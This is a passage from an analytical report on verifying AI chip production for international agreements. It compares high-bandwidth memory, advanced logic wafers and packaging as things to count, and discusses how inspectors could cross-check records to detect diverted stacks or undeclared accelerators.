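Continued sales also have a major drawback. In the example, a single foreign bonder could make enough stacks each year for 35,000 accelerators, provided the plant had enough good dies. Its sales record would cover only that machine, not the Chinese bonders beside it. Continued sales also wouldn't stop the move to domestic tools, which 이 attributes to a worldwide equipment shortage as well as American sanctions.

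Being able to track the machines is therefore a weak reason on its own to keep selling bonders. A better compromise might be to require export licences and approve some applications, on condition that the seller reports each machine's location and continues to service it. Governments would then get more information than they do under the present rules for bonders shipped from South Korea. This would work only while foreign machines were good enough for Chinese buyers to accept the conditions.

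Whatever governments decide about future sales, they could ask foreign vendors now for records of every bonder already shipped to China. According to an analysis cited by AI Frontiers, CXMT has probably bought enough equipment to make HBM through 2026 or 2027, so imported machines may account for much of its capacity for some time. The records would give inspectors a minimum count against which to check any future declaration. If vendors had shipped 20 bonders to a plant and China declared 15, inspectors would know to ask about the other five.

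## Is memory easier to count than accelerator arithmetic?

Even complete records of bonders and stacks would cover only the memory in an accelerator. A government could instead count processor dies or finished packages. Factories don't record accelerator arithmetic directly, so an inspector would have to multiply the number of dies or accelerators of each model by that model's rated speed.

The table compares HBM with the two alternatives outside China. "Advanced logic" means dies that foundries make with the 3- to 5-nanometre processes used for current AI processors. The shares come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* and cover the same four designers as before: NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon.

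| Test | HBM | Advanced logic | CoWoS packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main producers | Three companies | TSMC, with about 90% | TSMC |
| Four designers' share in 2025 | About 90% by value | About 10% of wafers | About 87% of capacity |
| Unit | Stack of fixed capacity | Die whose speed depends on the number format | Package, one per accelerator |
| Company figures | Occasional HBM revenue | Quarterly revenue by process | No capacity figures |
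| Tracing before assembly | Standard part that may suit several designs | Part for one design | Dies and stacks already together |

Logic has fewer producers than memory, but one company can have many sites. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that TSMC has nearly 20 plants under construction worldwide. The memory companies are adding sites too. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), a prospectus for American investors, describes new packaging plants in Cheongju, due for completion by the end of 2027, and Indiana, due to open in the second half of 2028.

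### How much of each part goes into AI chips

The main advantage of counting HBM is that little of it goes into products other than AI accelerators, so an analyst has little to subtract. Epoch AI's figures for 2025 add up to about 3.8 million advanced logic wafers worldwide. The four designers used about 380,000 of them, and the other 3.4 million went mostly into phones, computers and networking equipment. Apple alone probably used more 3-nanometre wafers than the four designers combined.

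If an analyst estimates AI wafers by subtracting other uses from the total, overestimating those uses by 1% would miss about 34,500 AI wafers, or 9% of the AI total. At 40 good dies per wafer and two dies per accelerator, those wafers could make 690,000 accelerators. A 1% error in the non-AI part of the HBM market would change the AI HBM figure by only about 0.1%.

TSMC's own figures suggest that AI's share of advanced logic may be higher than 10%. In its *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), TSMC said AI accelerators made up a "high-teens percent" of its $122 billion revenue in 2025. If that means 17% to 19%, they brought in $21 billion to $23 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers spent $15.3 billion on logic and CoWoS together. Other customers, wrong price assumptions or a broader definition of "AI accelerator" could explain the difference.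 If all of TSMC's accelerator revenue came from advanced logic, AI's share of advanced logic would be about 18% to 21%, still far below its share of HBM.

The figures of "over 90%" for packaging and "about 12%" for logic come from another Epoch AI estimate, which uses smaller totals for world supply. Epoch AI's *Methodology* implies that the four designers used about 560,000 CoWoS wafers in 2025. That is 87% of the supply figure in *Methodology* but about 93% of the midpoint of the other estimate's range. Both estimates use the same TSMC capacity figures, but the other estimate measures capacity over a period about eight weeks earlier, when TSMC had less of it.

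The four designers' share also leaves out HBM that other companies use in AI chips. The four designers used only about 66% of HBM in 2024, when Chinese companies were still buying large amounts, much of it for AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* lists Huawei, Cambricon, Meta and Microsoft among the designers it doesn't track, so AI's share of HBM in 2025 was probably above 90%.

However, the 90% is a share of spending, and the other buyers may have bought cheaper stacks. Suppose they spent their $3.5 billion on 16 GB stacks at $12 per gigabyte, while the four designers paid $13.92 per gigabyte for stacks averaging 32 GB. The four would then have bought about 71 million stacks and the others 18 million, which would make the four designers' share of stacks only 80%.

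Separating AI chips from other advanced logic will probably become less of a problem. Epoch AI expects AI to take a larger share of advanced logic as chips such as NVIDIA's Rubin move to 3 nanometres. If that share reached 40%, a 1% error in the estimate for all other uses would change the AI total by only 1.5%.

Sorting is also much easier inside a foundry. Every chip design needs its own photomasks, the patterned plates used to print its circuits, and the foundry has to keep track of which masks go with which wafers. An inspector with access to those records could count AI wafers directly. HBM's advantage is therefore largest for outside analysts.

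### Which unit is clearer?

A 36 GB stack holds 36 GB regardless of who buys it, but NVIDIA publishes several speeds for the same H100. The chip performs 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion with 8-bit numbers. It can also exploit sparsity by skipping calculations where a number is zero, which doubles both speeds if two of every four numbers are zero. Many AI models don't have zeros in that pattern, so they don't reach the doubled speeds.

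Newer chips have an even wider range of rated speeds. NVIDIA rates the B300, its Blackwell Ultra accelerator, at about 2,500 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 15,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, or 20,000 trillion with sparsity. Two analysts who agree on how many B300s exist could therefore report totals that differ by a factor of eight, depending on which rating they use.

An agreement could remove most of this ambiguity by naming a number format and ignoring sparsity. Koopmanschap and Barten mention another measure, total processing performance, which American export rules use. It multiplies speed by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores about 15,800 with either 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. A B300 scores about 40,000 with 16-bit numbers and 60,000 with 4-bit ones, so the rules also have to specify that the highest score counts.

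Memory capacity is simpler to count than arithmetic, though an accelerator's listed capacity can be lower than its installed capacity. The H200 has six 24 GB stacks, which hold 144 GB, but NVIDIA lists only 141 GB. An analyst who worked back from the listed figure would undercount the memory by about 2%.

Comparing stacks with FLOP/s is also slightly unfair, because a processor die is as easy to define as a stack. The problems with precision and sparsity arise only when an analyst converts dies into speed. Converting stacks into speed raises the same problems and also requires finding out which accelerators the stacks went into.

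For some purposes, no conversion is necessary. Epoch AI says memory bandwidth often limits how fast chips can run AI models for users, and it treats total HBM bandwidth as a rough measure of the world's capacity to run them. It estimates that the AI chips shipped since 2022 have a combined bandwidth of 70 million TB/s, and that this total has grown 4.1-fold each year. An agreement about how widely companies can run AI models might therefore measure memory directly. But the draft treaty from Scher and colleagues limits the operations used in training, so arithmetic is more relevant there.

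### Converting memory into arithmetic

Suppose inspectors confirm that memory plants shipped 288 million GB of HBM. That would be enough for 3.6 million H100s, 2.0 million H200s or 1 million B300s. The next table converts these chip counts into H100-equivalents, using 16-bit speeds without sparsity and ignoring packaging losses. It also shows the result for 10 million stacks, assuming five stacks per H100, six per H200 and eight per newer chip.

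| Accelerator | Memory | Speed relative to H100 | H100-equivalents from 288 million GB | H100-equivalents from 10 million stacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 1.0 | 3.6 million | 2.0 million |
| H200 | 141 GB | 1.0 | 2.0 million | 1.7 million |
| B300 | 288 GB | 2.5 | 2.5 million | 3.2 million |
| Rubin | 288 GB | 4.0 | 4.0 million | 5.1 million |

Chips can therefore differ by a factor of two in arithmetic per gigabyte and a factor of three in arithmetic per stack. Their ranking also depends on the unit, since an H100 has more arithmetic per gigabyte than a B300 but less per stack.

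The count of H100-equivalents also changes at lower precision. In each chip's fastest format without sparsity, a B300 is about 7.6 times as fast as an H100. If the 288 million GB all went into B300s, it would represent 7.6 million H100-equivalents in those formats, compared with 2.5 million at 16 bits.

The H20, which NVIDIA slowed down to meet American export rules, is a more extreme case. It has 96 GB of memory but only about 15% of the H100's 16-bit speed. If all 288 million GB went into H20s, it would supply 3 million accelerators with the combined 16-bit speed of about 450,000 H100s.

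Recording the generation and capacity of each stack would narrow these ranges considerably. The H100 uses 16 GB stacks, the H200 24 GB stacks and the B300 36 GB stacks, while Rubin uses the newer HBM4. But the deliberately slowed H20 uses the same 16 GB HBM3 stacks as the much faster H100, so no memory count could tell them apart, though a count of accelerators by model could.

### When accelerator sales hide the memory

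An analyst who starts from accelerator sales has the opposite problem. NVIDIA's accounts combine sales of the H100 and H200. The two have the same arithmetic speed, so a million of them are a million H100-equivalents whatever the mix, but their total memory could be anywhere from 80 million to 141 million GB.

Epoch AI had to model the mix. It assumed that the H200's share of sales rose along an S-shaped curve and fitted the curve to six pieces of public evidence. Four of them are estimates of the H200's share:

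| Quarter | H200 share of H100 and H200 shipments |
|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2024 | about 5% |
| Third quarter of 2024 | about 25% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | about 55% |
| First quarter of 2025 | about 85% |

Some of these are Epoch AI's readings of vague statements. For example, when TrendForce reported that the H200's share remained "limited", Epoch AI took that to mean 25%. The other two pieces of evidence are totals of about 2 million H200s made, and about 4 million H100s and H200s sold outside China by October 2025. The H200 total relies partly on a press report of how many H200s China might be allowed to buy.

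If H200s made up 55% of a million H100s and H200s, the accelerators would contain about 114 million GB of memory. If the true share were 40% or 70%, the total would be 104 million or 123 million GB, an error of about 8% either way. This makes arithmetic easier to count than memory when analysts work from sales. It doesn't affect an inspector at a memory plant, who can count the stacks before they go into either accelerator.

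### What the companies publish

Every quarter, TSMC reports the share of its wafer revenue that came from each process. In 2025, 24% came from its 3-nanometre process and 36% from its 5-nanometre process. By the third quarter of 2026, according to 郑, the shares were 33% for 3-nanometre, 28% for 5-nanometre and 8% for the new 2-nanometre process.

An analyst can estimate the number of wafers by dividing this revenue by an estimated price per wafer. Epoch AI divides $8.01 billion of 3-nanometre revenue in the fourth quarter of 2025 by $20,000 per wafer to get about 400,000 wafers. Its price range of $17,000 to $22,000 gives between 364,000 and 471,000. SemiAnalysis estimated 385,000 for the same quarter, and the two firms' figures for the rest of 2025 differ by 6% to 13%. These differences are much smaller than the 45% gap between the two world HBM totals for the second quarter of 2026, one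 based on Samsung and the other on SK Hynix.

The memory companies publish HBM figures only occasionally. SK hynix's prospectus gives the company's share of the HBM market as 56.4% in the first quarter of 2026, close to Counterpoint's 58%. But the prospectus figure comes from another research firm, IDC.

TSMC's reporting is much less helpful on AI chips specifically. Its "high-performance computing" category made up 58% of revenue in 2025, about three times the share it attributed to AI accelerators. The category grew to 68% in the third quarter of 2026, but that doesn't show how much of the growth came from AI. Outside analysts can therefore estimate total logic output fairly well, but not how much of it is AI chips. Total HBM output is harder to estimate, but nearly all of it is used with AI chips.

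### Packaging as a third place to count

AI accounts for almost as large a share of packaging output as of HBM output, and packages are more useful to count because each working package is one accelerator. An inspector at a packaging plant could also see the dies and stacks arrive and the accelerators leave.

Packaging, however, is hard to measure from outside. TSMC doesn't disclose its CoWoS capacity, so Epoch AI relies on analysts' figures of 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 and 90,000 to 110,000 at the end of 2026. The number of packages per wafer depends on the accelerator's size.

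Output can also be lower than capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity in the fourth quarter of 2024 but only 84% a year later. The remaining 16% could reflect idle machines, other customers' chips or errors in the model. For Google, Epoch AI estimates 81,000 wafers in 2025, while JP Morgan estimates 96,000 for Broadcom, Google's design partner. JP Morgan's figure may include chips for Broadcom's other customers.

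TSMC's lead is strongest in the largest packages. Its chairman, C.C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that the company was mass-producing packages five times the size of a reticle, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. He believed no other company could do so yet. Other companies can make smaller packages, and Chinese companies package accelerators in China, so watching TSMC alone wouldn't be enough.

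A packaging count also misses parts that never reach the packaging plant. Loose HBM stacks are a particular concern because they follow common standards, so a stack that NVIDIA could use might also suit another company's accelerator. A stolen Blackwell die, by contrast, is useful only to someone who can build the rest of a Blackwell package. Memory therefore needs closer tracking than logic dies between the factory and the packaging plant.

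Once memory and processor dies are packaged into an accelerator, tracing the accelerator traces both. Counting either at the factory doesn't show where the accelerator is. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house only 15% (about 3 million) of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although that project looked only for large data centres. Satellites can reliably find sites of more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones.

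### CXMT's memory and SMIC's processor dies

In China, the comparison is between CXMT and SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker, which makes processor dies for Huawei's Ascend accelerators. SMIC publishes its total wafer shipments but not its revenue by process, so the method used for TSMC doesn't work here. Outside estimates put its most advanced lines at tens of thousands of wafers a month. Those lines also make Huawei's phone processors, and the split between the two isn't public.

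Analysts also have to separate HBM from other memory when counting China's output. Only about 9% of CXMT's wafers are likely to be for HBM at the end of 2026, and its HBM yield is uncertain. But an analyst can still use the estimate of 4.5 million to 9 million stacks a year to judge which part limits production.

Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two processor dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Each die is about 665 square millimetres, so a wafer has room for about 80. The next table shows how many 910Cs China could make in a year from new domestic parts, assuming 40% of the dies work and before packaging losses.

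| SMIC wafers a month for Ascend | Limit set by processor dies | Output with 4.5 million stacks | Output with 9 million stacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 576,000 | 563,000 | 576,000 |
| 6,000 | 1.15 million | 563,000 | 1.13 million |
| 10,000 | 1.92 million | 563,000 | 1.13 million |

If SMIC uses more than about 6,000 wafers a month for Ascend, memory limits the number of accelerators throughout this range. Even a perfect count of SMIC's dies would then overstate that number. In the bottom row, the overstatement is 70% with 9 million stacks and 240% with 4.5 million. Given the size of SMIC's advanced lines, HBM is probably the tighter limit for this kind of accelerator, so counting HBM is more informative than counting dies.

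Stockpiles could change that. Chinese companies may still have some of the stacks they bought from Samsung, and Huawei reportedly also obtained processor dies from TSMC through an intermediary. Huawei could use either stockpile to build accelerators that don't appear in current production.

Some AI chips also don't use HBM, and many Chinese ones may go without it in 2027. A count of SMIC's AI dies would include these Chinese chips, but an HBM count would miss them. It would also miss AI processors that the American companies Groq and Cerebras have built with working memory on the processor itself.

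Two countries that use the same number of stacks may get very different amounts of arithmetic from them. AI Frontiers treats a 910C as roughly comparable to an H100, so 10 million stacks in 910Cs would provide about 1.25 million H100-equivalents. The same stacks in Rubin accelerators would provide 5.1 million. A country's share of world HBM could therefore greatly overstate its share of AI arithmetic.

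### Using the counts to check each other

Scher and colleagues would use a memory count mainly to check the other counts. The last quarter of 2024 shows how this can work. Epoch AI estimates that the four American designers used 98% of CoWoS capacity that quarter but only 64% of HBM. TSMC had little packaging capacity left for anyone else, so the obvious explanation for the remaining memory is the Chinese stockpiling before the December export controls. The packaging figure would not have looked unusual by itself, but without it the HBM figure could have meant that other companies were packaging more AI chips at TSMC.

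These estimates are not fully independent, though, because Epoch AI calculates the use of logic, memory and packaging from the same accelerator sales. If it overestimates NVIDIA's sales by 10%, all three estimates will rise, so agreement between them would be weak evidence that the sales figure was right. A better check would compare the memory companies' shipments with separate records from TSMC.

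Inspectors could make that comparison in detail. Suppose memory companies deliver 10 million stacks for B300s and TSMC makes 2.5 million B300 dies. Each supply is enough for 1.25 million packages. If the packaging plant declares that it started 1.2 million, it should have 400,000 stacks and 100,000 dies left. If inspectors find the dies but not the stacks, someone has probably diverted memory. If both are missing, the plant may have built 50,000 undeclared accelerators.

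To hide 10,000 working B300s at a packaging yield of 95%, a cheat would need about 84,000 stacks and 21,000 dies, as well as time on the packaging line. At least two companies, usually in different countries, would have to falsify their records or fail to notice the loss, which is much harder to arrange than one false count.

The check requires a breakdown by model, because accelerators use different ratios of memory to logic. An H200 has six memory stacks for its one processor die, while a B300 has eight for its two, or four per die. Ten million stacks could match either 1.7 million H200 dies or 2.5 million B300 dies. Without the breakdown, a company could hide missing dies by claiming that it had changed its mix of products.

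Outside estimates are too rough to catch small diversions this way. If two independent estimates each have a typical error of 10%, they will often differ by about 14% even when nobody is cheating. In a year when the world makes 10 million accelerators, that is a difference of 1.4 million accelerators. Comparing public estimates can expose an event as large as the 2024 stockpiling, but finding 10,000 hidden accelerators requires factory records.

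The method is also weaker in China, where one government has authority over CXMT, SMIC and the packaging plants and could make all their declarations match. Inspectors would need evidence from outside the country, such as foreign vendors' records of the bonders at CXMT and the lithography machines at SMIC.
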